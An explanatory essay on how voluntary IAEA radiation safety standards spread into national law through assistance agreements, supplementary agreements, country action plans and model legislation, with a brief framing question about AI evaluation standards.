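# How non-binding IAEA safety standards spread into national law through technical assistance, and whether AI evaluation standards could spread the same way

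## What IAEA safety standards are and why they are not binding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for military purposes. States founded it in 1957, after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. Since 1958 the agency has also published safety standards, which consist of principles, requirements and guides for protecting people and the environment from radiation. They cover nuclear power plants, medical uses of radiation, industrial gauges, radioactive waste, transport and emergencies.

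IAEA safety standards are voluntary for a state's own activities. Many national nuclear and radiation laws follow them anyway, and the IAEA's technical help to its members may be one reason. Governments are now working on shared methods for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, without a worldwide treaty to make them binding, which raises the question of whether those methods could spread in a similar way.

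The IAEA has 178 member states, 2,338 staff and a regular budget of €333 million a year, according to its training lecture *Overview of International Safety Standards*. All members sit in the General Conference, which meets annually. A smaller Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions, and a Director General heads the staff. Much of the agency's practical help to states goes through its technical cooperation programme, which provides experts, training and equipment at their request. In a 2024 paper, the Vienna Group of Ten, whose member states act together in talks on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, counted 146 IAEA members that had taken part in technical cooperation, 35 of them least developed countries.

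### Article III.A.6

The IAEA's power over safety comes from Article III.A.6 of its founding treaty, the Statute, which authorises the agency to "establish or adopt" safety standards, in consultation with the United Nations bodies concerned, to protect health and minimise danger to life and property. The agency is also to provide for the application of these standards to its own operations and to assisted operations. Assisted operations are those that use materials, services, equipment, facilities or information that the agency supplied, or that others supplied at its request or under its control or supervision.

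In all other cases, the agency needs states' consent to apply its standards. When states cooperate under a bilateral or multilateral arrangement, the agency may apply its standards if the parties ask. Within a single country, it may apply them only "at the request of a State, to any of that State's activities" in atomic energy.

Suppose the agency supplies a public hospital with a radioactive source to treat cancer. The standards apply to the hospital's work with that source, but not to a private clinic that bought an identical one from a manufacturer, unless the government requests it or requires it in national law. Patients and staff face the same hazard in both places, and the only difference under the Statute is where the equipment came from.

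The agency's own operations are a small matter by comparison. It has laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and an independent regulator on its staff oversees their use of radiation. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, the agency has also invited a peer review mission, in which outside regulators visit and compare a system with the standards. Such missions normally go to states.

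Wolfram Tonhauser, then head of the IAEA's Nuclear and Treaty Law Section, described the standards in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) as binding "on the Agency" when it applies them to its own and to assisted operations. His wording is careful because Article III.A.6 gives the agency a task and does not itself address the hospital or its government. In the training lecture, the IAEA goes further and says that states receiving assistance "are obliged to apply" the standards. That obligation comes from a separate agreement, in which the state accepts the standards as a term of the assistance.

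The Statute gives no organ of the agency the power to order members to comply with the safety standards in everything they do. The General Conference may discuss any matter within the Statute, but it can only make recommendations to members. Article III.D adds that the agency must act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute and to any agreement between the agency and a state. The agency can, however, attach some conditions to its assistance. Article III.C forbids political, economic, military or other conditions that are incompatible with the Statute, but a safety condition is hard to call incompatible when the Statute itself provides for it.

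Governments still defend the political position behind the legal text, that nuclear safety is a national responsibility. In September 2026, Iran's delegation told the IAEA Board of Governors that responsibility for nuclear safety "rests exclusively with each State" (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a milder view in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, which describes the regulation of safety as a national responsibility and international standards as a way to promote consistency and give assurance.

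### Fundamentals, Requirements and Guides

The standards form a hierarchy of three levels. The top level, Safety Fundamentals, consists of a single document, the Fundamental Safety Principles of 2006, which sets one safety objective and ten principles. Principle 2 matters most for national law because it calls for an effective legal and governmental framework that includes an independent regulatory body, the national authority that licenses, inspects and enforces. A state has to legislate to meet this principle, since technical measures such as better shielding don't create a legal framework.

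The Safety Requirements rank below the Fundamentals and use the word "shall". Seven General Safety Requirements apply to all facilities and activities, and Specific Safety Requirements apply to particular ones, such as research reactors or the transport of radioactive material. Part 1 of the general set covers the governmental, legal and regulatory framework. Part 3 (GSR Part 3, or the Basic Safety Standards) is the central text on radiation protection. It has 52 overarching requirements on the exposure of workers, patients and the public, with schedules of dose limits and of the levels below which a source needs no control.

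The Safety Guides use "should" to recommend ways of meeting the Requirements. One Guide covers industrial radiography, for example, and another covers large irradiation plants that use gamma rays, electrons or X-rays. A user may replace a measure recommended in a Guide with an equivalent one, but Requirements do not allow this substitution.

In a Safety Requirement, "shall" marks what a state or operator must do to meet the standard. If the state has never undertaken to meet it, the word creates no legal duty, unlike "shall" in an act of parliament, which courts enforce. ONR explains that any shortfall against a Requirement has to be put right, but it introduces the whole series as "not binding on states".

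Tonhauser and ONR both say the IAEA has developed or published more than 200 safety standards over the years, whereas Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025), refers to more than 130 existing ones. The smaller figure probably excludes standards that later editions have replaced.

### Who writes and approves them

Under *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a manual for IAEA staff, a technical officer in the secretariat proposes a standard and must show that the existing series has a gap or needs revision. The proposal goes first to one or more of five committees, which cover nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport safety, waste safety, and emergency preparedness. It then goes to the Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees the standards. The technical officer can start drafting only after these bodies agree that the document should exist, and works with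 outside experts, including some the committees propose.

The committees then review the draft, and the agency sends it to all member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. The technical officer records in a table how each comment was handled. If an observer organisation and a state disagree, the state's comment takes precedence. The committees review the text again, mainly to check that comments were handled properly, and the Commission then endorses it. Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements then go to the Board of Governors for approval, while Safety Guides are published under the Director General's authority.

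The minimum times that the manual gives for each step add up to about 31 months for a text that goes to the Board and 28 months for a Guide. Rostechnadzor reported that in December 2025 the Commission backed a shorter procedure, with one stage of review instead of two and 60 days for comments. The change is part of a wider long-term plan that was still awaiting implementation in September 2026, when the European Union told the Board that it looked forward to the plan being implemented (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026).

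Most of the people who negotiate the standards are regulators, and Tonhauser noted that lawyers take no part in the process. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, every member state may nominate senior representatives, who consult at home and present a national view. According to the IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards*, the Commission's members are senior officials responsible for national standards and regulatory documents, and the Director General appoints them for four years. An official who has spent two or three years arguing over a Requirement in Vienna may well be responsible for the matching regulation at home, which helps explain why the standards spread easily into national law.

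At first the agency's leadership chose the committees' members purely for technical competence. It later opened the committees to all member states, which Tonhauser attributed to a wish "to promote broader adherence to the safety standards". By 2009 the transport committee had more than 120 members and each of the others had about 35.

The committees adopt texts by consensus. In the training lecture, the IAEA explains that a country that stays silent while a standard is being drafted or revised has no objections, but silence can have other causes. The committees normally meet twice a year, in English, and each state as a rule pays for its own representative, although the agency can make exceptions and a state may name a corresponding member who comments in writing. A regulator with a handful of staff may have no view on a draft because nobody had time to read it. Consensus is therefore solid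 evidence that no government objected strongly enough to hold up the text, but weaker evidence that the states with the least capacity, which are also likely to need the most assistance, helped to shape it.

### From a standard to a rule of national law

An IAEA standard is not a statute, a regulation or a licence condition. A statute here means an act that a national legislature passes, not the IAEA's founding treaty, which is also called the Statute. The act empowers a minister or the regulatory body to issue regulations, which are more detailed and bind everyone within their scope. The regulatory body can then attach conditions to an individual licence, and these bind only the licence holder.

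A country can use an act, a regulation and a licence to give legal force to the IAEA's limit on the radiation dose a worker may receive in a year. The Basic Safety Standards give the limit in a schedule, but if an employer exceeds it, that alone does not break the law. The national act may only require employers to protect workers and empower the regulator to set limits. Exceeding the limit becomes unlawful once a regulation contains it. A licence condition might then set a stricter limit for one hospital or factory.

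As Tonhauser puts it, states may adopt the standards "at their own discretion", and they can do so in several ways. One is reference, where a binding text points to the IAEA's document or takes it as its authority. The clearest example is the European agreement on carrying dangerous goods by road, which relies on the IAEA's transport regulations. A country that applies the agreement to its lorries is in effect applying the IAEA's rules.

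Rewriting takes more work because national officials have to read the international text and put its content into their own rules. According to the IAEA's *International obligations and arrangements for international cooperation*, Luxembourg did this in 2006, when it put the provisions of the voluntary Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources into national regulations. The code is closely related to the safety standards.

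A state short of legal drafters can copy or adapt a model text. The IAEA's *Handbook on nuclear law* (2010) collects model provisions on all aspects of nuclear law for governments writing or revising an act.

Britain is an example of the loosest relationship, in which the regulator uses the standards as an informal benchmark. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess British plants against ONR's own Safety Assessment Principles and technical guides, rather than directly against the IAEA standards. ONR used the IAEA standards to benchmark its review of those principles, and does the same when it revises the guides.

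Some of these routes are easier to detect than others. References to the standards are easy to find in a legal text, and copied wording is nearly as easy, but a regulator that uses the standards as a yardstick may change what it demands without copying any of their wording. Comparing texts will therefore tend to understate the standards' influence in countries with old and confident regulators, and may overstate it where a government copied a model text and did little more.

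National uptake has also begun to affect the standards themselves. In its long-term plan, the IAEA (2025) says the standards should stay stable partly because member states may incorporate parts of them, especially the Fundamentals and Requirements, into national regulations. Frequent changes to the standards would leave those regulations out of date.

Article III.A.6 covers the agency's own laboratories and a hospital using a donated radiation source, but not a nearby clinic that bought its own. National laws, however, seldom distinguish between sources by who paid for them, and the IAEA has long expected states to follow its guidance beyond the projects it assists. In the 2010 handbook, it wrote that states moving towards nuclear power "will need to adopt legislation consistent with" the relevant treaties and "relevant voluntary guidance documents". In November 2026, an IAEA mission assessed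 Jordan's regulatory framework for nuclear and radiation safety, called it "well-established" and suggested improvements in line with the standards, according to *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

Technical assistance is an obvious possible reason why national laws match the IAEA standards, since roughly four in five member states have taken part in technical cooperation. The training lecture offers stronger evidence. It says the Board and the General Conference have asked that projects involving radiation sources go forward for approval only if the country has reached a certain minimum level of radiation safety, so approval now depends on the country as well as the project. But conventions, European directives and transport agreements have pushed national law in the same direction, often in the same states and years, and a law that matches the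 standards does not by itself show which of these influences produced it.

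## Safety standards as a condition of assistance, 1957–1979

On 31 March 1960 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved rules for attaching safety standards to the agency's assistance. *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (INFCIRC/18, 1960) set out a procedure for applying Article III.A.6 of the IAEA Statute. Under this procedure, a state that wanted a reactor, a radiation source or a visiting expert signed an agreement to comply with safety standards in the assisted operation.

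When the Board approved these rules, most of the standards did not yet exist. The agency had published only a manual, *Safe Handling of Radioisotopes*, which a panel of 13 scientists from ten countries drafted in 1958. According to the IAEA's 1961 article *Development of International Standards and Codes*, the agency chose this subject first partly because many states starting to use radioisotopes with its help had no national codes on handling them. The experts preparing the first Basic Safety Standards did not meet until autumn 1960. In the meantime, the agency judged states' proposals against other bodies' texts, such as the International Labour Office's model safety code for factories and the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

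### What the 1960 rules required

A state asking for help had to send the agency a brief description of the operation and, where appropriate, a statement of the safety standards it proposed to follow. The agency then decided whether standards applied. They applied to any assisted operation that might lead to a radiation hazard, with three exceptions.

One exception was for small amounts of radiation. The rules took their minimum quantities from the 1958 manual, which sorted radioactive isotopes into four classes of toxicity. They also set a threshold of 10 millirem (0.1 millisieverts) in any seven days for radiation from outside the body. The text joins the two tests with "and/or", so it is unclear whether an operation had to fall below both. Another exception covered help that the Board judged to make no substantial contribution to a device that produces radiation.

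The last exception was for radioactive material made in an assisted facility. The standards stopped applying to the material once it left the facility, unless the agency and the state agreed otherwise. For example, if the agency helped build a research reactor that made isotopes for hospitals, the standards applied to the reactor but not to the hospitals.

A state could propose other standards in place of the agency's if they were consistent with the agency's and "equally effective". The agency decided whether they met that test and what changes they needed. A state that used the agency's texts undertook to comply with the basic standards and the specialised regulations, but only to "endeavour" to provide the conditions recommended in codes of practice.

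The agreement also had to include continuing reporting duties. Every year the state had to report any exposures above the limits and the radioactive waste it had disposed of or released. It had to notify the agency of a major incident as early as possible, and within 48 hours of detecting it. A major incident was a dose of more than 12 rem (120 millisieverts) to any person, or a defect or failure that might cause one. The state then had to send a detailed technical report, with interim reports every six months until it was ready. If the state carried out its own checks on the operation, it had to send the agency copies of the results.

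For more hazardous operations, the agency could require much more information, including the design of the equipment, the training of the staff and the state's system for checking safety. It could also demand extra safety measures and inspect each operation up to twice a year, though the rules set no minimum number of inspections. Less hazardous operations had no routine inspections. The agency could make additional inspections of any operation under the standards after a major incident or on a specific instruction from the Board.

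### A cobalt-60 unit under the rules

Suppose that in 1962 the health ministry of a state with no radiation law asks for a cobalt-60 unit, a machine that treats cancer with gamma rays from a sealed radioactive source. The source has an activity of 2,000 curies, a plausible figure for such a machine (the curie is an older unit of radioactivity). The manual put cobalt-60 in its class of moderate toxicity, which gives these thresholds:

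| Cobalt-60 in the operation, and external dose | What followed under the 1960 rules |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 microcuries, and up to 10 millirem in seven days | No safety standards |
| More than that, but no more than 1 curie or 3 rem in 13 weeks | Safety standards, yearly reports and incident notices, but no routine inspections |
| More than 1 curie, or more than 3 rem in 13 weeks | The same duties, plus detailed plans on request and up to two routine inspections a year |

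The hospital's source is 200 million times the minimum quantity. It is also far above the inspection threshold, which the manual allowed to be adjusted for the type of work. Even the most generous adjustment, for storing stock solutions, would raise the threshold only a hundredfold, to 100 curies. The exception for minor help does not apply either, because the agency is supplying the machine.

Since the ministry has no national code to propose, it will probably accept the agency's standards. The ministry then describes the treatment room and its surroundings, the source, the shielding, the operators' experience and the records it will keep. If the agency finds the operators' training inadequate, it can require more.

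After the hospital starts treating patients, the ministry reports once a year. Then the source jams in the exposed position, and a technician receives 15 rem while pushing it back. Because the dose exceeds 12 rem, the ministry must notify the IAEA within 48 hours of detecting the incident. It would have to do the same if nobody had been in the room but the fault could have exposed someone to more than 12 rem. The agency may now carry out an extra inspection. The state remains responsible for safety measures throughout, and the agency has no liability.

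These duties end when the agency determines that the hazard is gone. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity about every 5.3 years, so the source would take roughly 145 years to decay to 10 microcuries. In practice, the duties would end when the hospital returned the old source or sent it for disposal.

### The Hong Kong agreements

The agency's agreements with Hong Kong, then a British territory, were much simpler than this procedure suggests. The agency signed the first, the *Agreement for the Provision of Technical Assistance*, on 14 April 1966 (IAEA 1966). Under it, the agency provided a radiochemistry expert for five and a half months and about $10,500 worth of equipment. The expert's main task was to help set up a teaching laboratory.

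Its safety clause has two sentences. The first provides that measures "will be taken to ensure" that the operations meet all pertinent agency standards, but it does not name who must take them. The second, in the IAEA text, requires reports on overexposures, major incidents and any official checks of the laboratory. The clause omits the yearly statement of radioactive waste and does not provide for inspections.

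The lack of inspections fits the 1960 rules if the laboratory used only small quantities, which seems likely for a place where students learned radiochemistry. The missing waste statement is harder to explain, because the rules listed such a statement among the provisions that agreements were to include.

The assistance also seems to have begun before the agency signed the first agreement. A second agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement for the Provision of Technical Assistance* (1967), describes the expert's earlier activities as "performed in 1965". If so, the safety clause was not a condition Hong Kong had to meet before the expert arrived.

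The second agreement extended the expert's work by nine months and provided another $13,500 of equipment to turn the laboratory into a radioisotope unit for all university departments. It repeated the IAEA's safety clause almost word for word. It also listed introducing a radiation protection service at the university among the expert's earlier tasks. Expert advice could therefore bring safety practice into an institution directly, and a radiation protection service would be useful for any radiation source the university owned, whoever had paid for it.

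The agency later tightened the wording. The IAEA text of an agreement for an expert in gamma spectroscopy, which identifies radioactive materials by the gamma rays they emit, states that "The Government shall apply" the pertinent standards. Hong Kong still had to send the same three kinds of report. When the expert's work ended, the government took ownership of the equipment and full responsibility for handling, operating and storing it.

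Hong Kong's basic radiation law predates these agreements, so they cannot explain it. The WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5124 (v.3)* (2016), a notification on import licences, dates the territory's Radiation Ordinance to 6 September 1957, more than eight years before the agency signed the first agreement. The assistance may still have changed how the university worked.

### From project agreements to a standing duty

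The Board planned to review the 1960 rules by January 1962 and every two years after that. The IAEA lists only one revision, INFCIRC/18/Rev.1, dated 1 April 1976, which changed the title from "The Agency's Health and Safety Measures" to "The Agency's Safety Standards and Measures". Later assistance agreements refer to the revised document for the definition of the standards and measures and for how the agency establishes further standards.

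By 1976 the agency was also extending its standards to nuclear power plants, and was working on a full set of safety codes and guides for building and operating them, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1975* (1976). The IAEA's *Bulletin* explained that the programme took account of the kinds of recommendations the agency needed for its own projects. The agency issued the first codes in 1978. *International law and nuclear energy*, a 1995 article by three IAEA officials (ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames), described them as mandatory where a state received assistance. Other states used them widely in drafting national regulations, but governments were not yet willing to make them binding on all states.

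On 21 February 1979 the IAEA's Board approved new terms for assistance, *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (INFCIRC/267, 1979). They require the agency to apply its safety standards and measures, "where relevant", to operations that use its technical assistance. The agency and the government must also conclude an agreement before the assistance begins. The terms cover all technical assistance from the agency, including projects that it carries out for another government or for the United Nations Development Programme, so a donor cannot exempt a recipient from the safety condition by paying for the project.

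The agency then drew up a standard treaty to replace the separate agreements for each project. Article II of this treaty, the *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*, requires the recipient government to apply the agency's standards and measures, as defined in INFCIRC/18/Rev.1, to operations that use the assistance. The government must also apply the safety standards that the agency establishes under that document, "as they may be revised from time to time".

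Under these last words, a state agrees in advance to standards not yet written. Greece, for example, has had a supplementary agreement since July 1979. When the Board approved revised Basic Safety Standards in September 1994, Greece had to apply the new edition to its assisted operations, even though it had signed no new agreement. The 1960 rules required the agency to consult a state before changing the standards for an existing operation, unless the state had waived that right in its agreement. Article II itself contains no such requirement.

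Hong Kong's clause changed in the same way. The 1966 version had covered one laboratory project and named three kinds of report. In the UK Government's *Revised Supplementary Agreement concerning the provision of Technical Assistance* (1983), Britain accepted Article II on the territory's behalf, and the clause now covered every future project under the agreement and incorporated the whole revised safety document.

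Supplementary agreements appealed to governments because they reduced paperwork. Herron (1982), who headed the IAEA's Legal Division, told the British mission in Vienna that a state with a supplementary agreement needed no further agreement for each project. By then 35 governments had entered into one. The IAEA (2024) counted 146 states with supplementary agreements as of 28 November 2024, the date of Grenada's agreement. Of the agreements on its list, 24 date from 1989.

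### How far the clause reached

British officials who handled the Hong Kong agreement paid little attention to Article II. A Department of Energy official wrote to the Foreign Office in *Technical Co-operation* (1982) that the agreement's "real point" was Article III, which forbids military use of the assistance and whose wording some states had opposed. The official added that the agency had not thought it necessary to clear the rest of the text with the Board, although the Board had approved the principle behind the safety clause in 1979. At the Foreign Office, Williams (1982), in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, picked out two questions: whether the text made clear that Britain was signing only for Hong Kong, and whether officials had properly consulted the Hong Kong government.

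These papers cover a single territory, which had accepted similar safety terms since the 1960s, but they suggest one reason the clause spread so widely. It was part of a package that states wanted for other reasons, and the arguments were about another part, the ban on military use.

The clause was also narrow. The Board plainly saw no conflict between a safety condition and the Statute's ban on incompatible conditions, because its 1979 principles listed both. But neither Article II nor the 1979 principles required a state to pass a radiation law for its whole territory, so the agency would have needed another basis for requiring one.

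It was also somewhat unclear how long the duty lasted. In the current model agreement, equipment becomes the government's property when it leaves customs, and the government takes on all liability for its use and disposal. Under Article V, the equipment remains subject to the ban on military use, but the article does not repeat the safety clause. A lawyer could argue that Article II still covers any operation that uses the assistance, because it has no end date. That seems the better reading, since a radiation source is just as dangerous after the government takes ownership.

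On paper, the agency could enforce the duty. If a state failed to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Statute allowed the agency to suspend or end its assistance and take back materials and equipment. Under the supplementary agreement, either side can also take a dispute to binding arbitration.

There is little evidence that the agency used these powers over safety. It did carry out technical reviews, and by 1961 it had evaluated the safety of a research reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. That review shows that the agency could examine a large installation in detail, but not that inspectors returned to hospitals and laboratories year after year to check that governments were keeping their commitments.

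The agency often refused requests for assistance, but the known reason is a lack of money. In 1975 states asked for experts and equipment worth about $7.3 million under the agency's regular programme, and the agency approved about $3.1 million, or 42.5%. The share had fallen from 52.5% in 1971 to 40.3% in 1972, which the IAEA attributed to its programme not keeping pace with members' growing needs. These totals do not give the reason for each refusal, so they cannot show whether any request was refused on safety grounds.

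The shortage could have given the agency some leverage, since it had to choose among requests and could have favoured states with sound safety arrangements. The figures do not show whether it did. ElBaradei and colleagues were describing the legal duty when they called the standards mandatory for assisted activities. How well states met that duty in these years is largely unknown.

### Why a narrow clause could lead to general rules

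Even if the agency never sent an inspector, a government that took the clause seriously had to make sure it would hear about major incidents. It had promised to notify the agency within 48 hours of detecting one, but a hospital or university handled the source. A ministry could order its own hospital to report incidents. To require the same of an independent university or a private company, it needed a legal power, such as a regulation or a licence condition.

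Radiation doses are also hard to divide between assisted and unassisted work. Suppose a nurse operates the donated cobalt unit in the morning and, in the afternoon, an X-ray machine that the hospital bought itself. If the hospital measures only her dose from the donated unit, it cannot tell whether her total dose has exceeded the annual limit. It has to monitor all her work, and it then makes little sense to have different rules for the two machines.

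The 1960 rules gave states a further reason to write a national code. Once the agency had accepted a code as equally effective, the state could submit it again for its next project instead of starting negotiations over. The safest way to gain acceptance was to write a code that resembled the agency's own. In its 1961 article, the IAEA described the coming Basic Safety Standards both as a "yardstick" for judging national rules in assisted operations and as a guide for states writing their own codes.

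The same article shows how one set of rules could be compulsory for operations the agency ran or assisted and voluntary for all others. In September 1960 the Board authorised the Director General to apply new transport regulations to the agency's own and assisted operations, and at the same meeting recommended them to all members as a basis for national law. An official who had learned to use the regulations for an assisted shipment already knew the text the Board wanted the country to adopt.

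States could also get help drafting laws and regulations. In December 1969 the IAEA, the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization convened a working group in Vienna, which outlined the basic elements of a radiation protection law. The outline appears in the IAEA's *Experience and Trends in Nuclear Law* (1972), together with a survey of atomic energy legislation in Asia and the Far East. An undated IAEA article reports that the agency's legal staff had advised 35 countries on basic laws and safety regulations. This help went beyond anything the assistance clause could require, and its effect is hard to separate from the clause's.

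Other suppliers could use the same method. ElBaradei and colleagues give the example of physical protection, the protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The agency's recommendations were not binding, but it required states receiving its assistance to apply them, and several governments put an equivalent requirement into their own agreements with nuclear partners. A country that dealt with several suppliers might then meet similar terms from each and could satisfy them all with a single national rule.

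These incentives were strongest in a state that expected many projects in several institutions over many years. A state with one donated cobalt unit in one public hospital could satisfy the clause by issuing instructions to the hospital's staff.

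## From single projects to national radiation law in the 1990s

Between 1984 and 1992 the IAEA's Radiation Protection Advisory Teams carried out more than 60 missions, assessing how each country controlled radiation and advising the authorities on what to improve. In 1993 the agency surveyed the states in its technical cooperation programme and found that at least 52 lacked a radiation safety system that met its standards. The teams had already visited most of them. Paulo Barretto, a director in the agency's technical cooperation department, wrote in the IAEA's *Bulletin* in 1999 that these states were evidently not following the advice.

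The IAEA gave its General Conference a similar account in *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Waste Safety* (1996). It reported that most of the countries it had helped with safety had become aware that radiation and waste safety mattered. Without systematic follow-up, however, this awareness had generally not led them to build adequate national infrastructures, meaning radiation laws, a regulatory body, and the experts and technical services that support them.

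In 1996 the IAEA was running more than 150 safety projects, worth about $14 million in total. About a third concerned nuclear safety and the rest radiation and waste safety. By Barretto's count, the agency spent more than $54 million on radiation protection in 97 developing countries from 1989 to 1998. With that money, a hospital could get trained staff and a laboratory for measuring radiation doses while the country still had no law requiring other hospitals to measure doses.

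Barretto concluded that more assistance alone would not motivate governments to legislate. The supplementary agreements partly explain this, because they required states to apply the standards only in the operations that received assistance. The 1993 survey covered states that were taking part in technical cooperation, so having a weak national system had clearly not excluded them.

Radiation sources also move beyond the projects that supply them. A factory may close and sell a gauge containing cobalt-60 for scrap, and the metal may end up in a recycling plant where nobody knows it is radioactive. A safety agreement with the factory does not protect the recycling plant, so the country needs a register of sources and a regulator that can trace them. According to the IAEA, some of the new states that emerged from the Soviet Union suddenly became responsible for large quantities of radioactive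 material without any system for keeping it safe.

The IAEA later justified its new approach by citing serious incidents in eight countries, including Brazil, Ghana and Thailand. Several of these happened after 1993, so those later incidents can explain why the work continued but not why it began.

### What the Basic Safety Standards presuppose

The agency measured national systems against the Basic Safety Standards, which it published in 1996 as Safety Series No. 115. Five other organisations sponsored the standards: the Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Labour Organization, the World Health Organization, the Pan American Health Organization and the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD. The IAEA took the quantities and units mainly from the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements, and adapted many principles from a 1988 text on nuclear power plants.

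The standards have two main layers. The Principal Requirements apply to every practice, meaning any activity that adds to people's exposure to radiation. The Detailed Requirements cover the protection of workers, patients and the public, as well as possible accidents. Most duties fall on employers and on licensees, the people or organisations that hold a licence for a radiation source.

Before acquiring a radiation source, a licensee must notify the regulator of its intention, apply for permission, assess the exposures that could result, and give evidence that the benefits of the practice outweigh the harm. Once it starts work, it must keep doses below the limits and as low as reasonably achievable, keep records, and investigate and report any breach.

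The standards' preamble presumes that "a national infrastructure is in place" through which the government can carry out its responsibilities, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Cooperation in Nuclear, Radiation, Transport Safety* (2004). At least 52 states did not yet have that infrastructure.

The presumption is hard to avoid because many of the requirements make no sense without a regulator. An authority has to issue licences before anyone can be a licensee, and somebody has to judge whether an applicant's evidence of benefit is good enough. Even the exemptions for very weak sources need a decision. For example, a device that gives a dose rate of no more than 1 microsievert per hour at 10 centimetres can be exempt only if the regulator has approved that type of device.

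A health ministry could meet the old project conditions by issuing instructions to one hospital's staff. That was not enough for the 1996 standards, which required the hospital to get permission from a body other than itself. The IAEA guidance document *Organization and implementation of a national regulatory infrastructure* (TECDOC-1067, 1999) states that full implementation requires the government to establish an independent regulatory authority through legislation.

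TECDOC-1067 also links this requirement to assistance. It states that countries receiving nuclear or radiation assistance from the IAEA or any of four other organisations "are expected" to implement the Basic Safety Standards, or equivalent ones, as a condition of their agreements. It argues that only an adequate national infrastructure can ensure that they do.

This goes further than the supplementary agreement. A government that disagreed could have replied, correctly, that it had never promised to regulate private clinics.

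### From a standard to a list of missing laws

The agency's new strategy, which a policy seminar endorsed in 1994, started with a Country Safety Profile. The profile described a country's radiation and waste safety infrastructure and helped the agency judge whether the country complied with the Basic Safety Standards. The agency prepared profiles for existing and potential recipients of assistance.

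IAEA staff and regional experts then looked for weaknesses. In some countries they found little or no information about what radiation sources existed or what laws applied to them. They drafted a work plan, consulted their national counterparts and usually sent the resulting action plan to the government for approval. By August 1996 many governments had approved theirs.

The table below shows how a requirement could become a legislative task. Its findings are invented, but the gaps are the kind that the agency's staff were looking for.

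| What the standards presuppose | What a profile might record | What the action plan would then include |
|---|---|---|
| An authority grants and withdraws licences | No act creates a regulatory body | An act that creates one and gives it powers |
| Holders of sources have notified the authority | Nobody knows how many sources there are | Regulations on notification, and a national inventory |
| Workers' doses stay within limits | Only one hospital's internal rules contain limits | Regulations with dose limits, and a service to measure doses |
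| Breaches have consequences | The law provides no penalties | Powers to suspend licences and impose fines |

An action plan was easier for a ministry to use than the standards because it listed what was missing in that country and who had to supply it. Barretto wrote that a state had to approve its plan formally before the agency would start work on it, and that this approval committed the state to the legislation as well as the staff and money. The plans allowed five years or less for meeting the Basic Safety Standards.

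A government could approve a plan, but usually only its parliament could pass the law. The agency therefore expected the first of the plan's four milestones, regulatory control of radiation sources, to be the hardest to reach. It planned for its staff to work on draft legislation with national officials, and to visit and brief ministers and members of parliament. This would involve the agency more closely in a country's politics than sending an expert to advise a hospital ever had.

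When the agency launched its project to upgrade national systems in 1993, it expected to help a fairly small number of countries each year. It then found about 50 more countries in need than it had estimated, and by 1996 it was targeting 53 (later documents give 51 or 52). It appointed four regional experts, to be based in Addis Ababa, Beirut, Bratislava and San José, and set 2000 as the target year for basic improvements.

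The upgrading projects may initially have reached only half of the countries that needed them. Gonzalez (1999) warned in *Strengthening the Safety of Radiation Sources & the Security of Radioactive Materials* that more than 110 countries might lack the minimum infrastructure for controlling sources. By 2004, 92 states were participating in the projects.

### The model law and regulations

The agency was helping so many countries at once that it needed a text each could adapt. By August 1996 its radiation safety division and the regional experts had prepared a model law and model regulations. In February 1999 the agency published TECDOC-1067, an interim report for comment that contains a "sample" version of each. The report also takes account of generic regulations that a Latin American cooperation programme drafted in 1997.

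The sample law has only twelve articles. Article 4 is the most important because it prohibits people from doing almost anything with a radiation source, from importing it to disposing of it, unless they follow the regulatory authority's requirements. Article 5 empowers the authority to issue regulations, grant licences, inspect, enforce and impose penalties. Other articles give its inspectors access to premises, fund the authority from the national budget and connect it with the customs service.

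A state had to fill in several blanks:

- the name of the regulatory authority, for which the text suggests a nuclear safety office or the labour ministry
- who heads it, and whether the president, the prime minister or parliament makes the appointment
- who sets the maximum penalty
- who settles disputes with other regulators
- the date on which the law takes effect

The state also had to specify in the regulations which sources need only notification, who may give binding interpretations, and which body prosecutes deliberate violations.

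Almost all of these blanks concerned institutions. The text already supplied the rules on radiation, so a government that only filled in the blanks would decide who regulated radiation but leave most of the rules to the IAEA. TECDOC-1067 instead told governments to review their existing laws first, since most countries would already have some, and to adapt the text to their own legal systems.

The explanatory notes also made concessions to poor countries. They accepted that a regulator might lack formal independence from the bodies that promote or use radiation, and might even sit within the same government structure, as long as it was independent in practice. They advised against copying the systems of countries at a very different social and economic level.

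The sample law lets the regulator charge fees and collect fines, but the money goes to the treasury. If the regulator could keep the money, people might suspect it of issuing fines to pay its own staff.

#### How closely the texts follow the standards

The sample regulations follow the Basic Safety Standards very closely. Their 13 parts fill about 50 pages before the annexes and range from general provisions and licensing to medical exposure, waste, transport and emergencies. According to TECDOC-1067, they convert all the Principal Requirements into regulations. Many provisions keep wording very similar to the original, and most of the definitions come from the standards' glossary.

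The drafters left out complex nuclear facilities. They also left out registration, a simpler form of permission that the standards allow for lower-risk sources, because the countries concerned were unlikely to have many sources suitable for it. For emergencies, the regulations cover only what licensees must do about accidents involving their own sources, because decisions about a wider emergency often belong to higher levels of government.

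By contrast, the agency based the sample law on draft requirements for legal and governmental infrastructure, dated May 1998, that had not yet been published. States could therefore enact a law based on an IAEA standard before the standard was final. A later IAEA Safety Guide covers similar topics, including the legal basis for a regulator and its independence.

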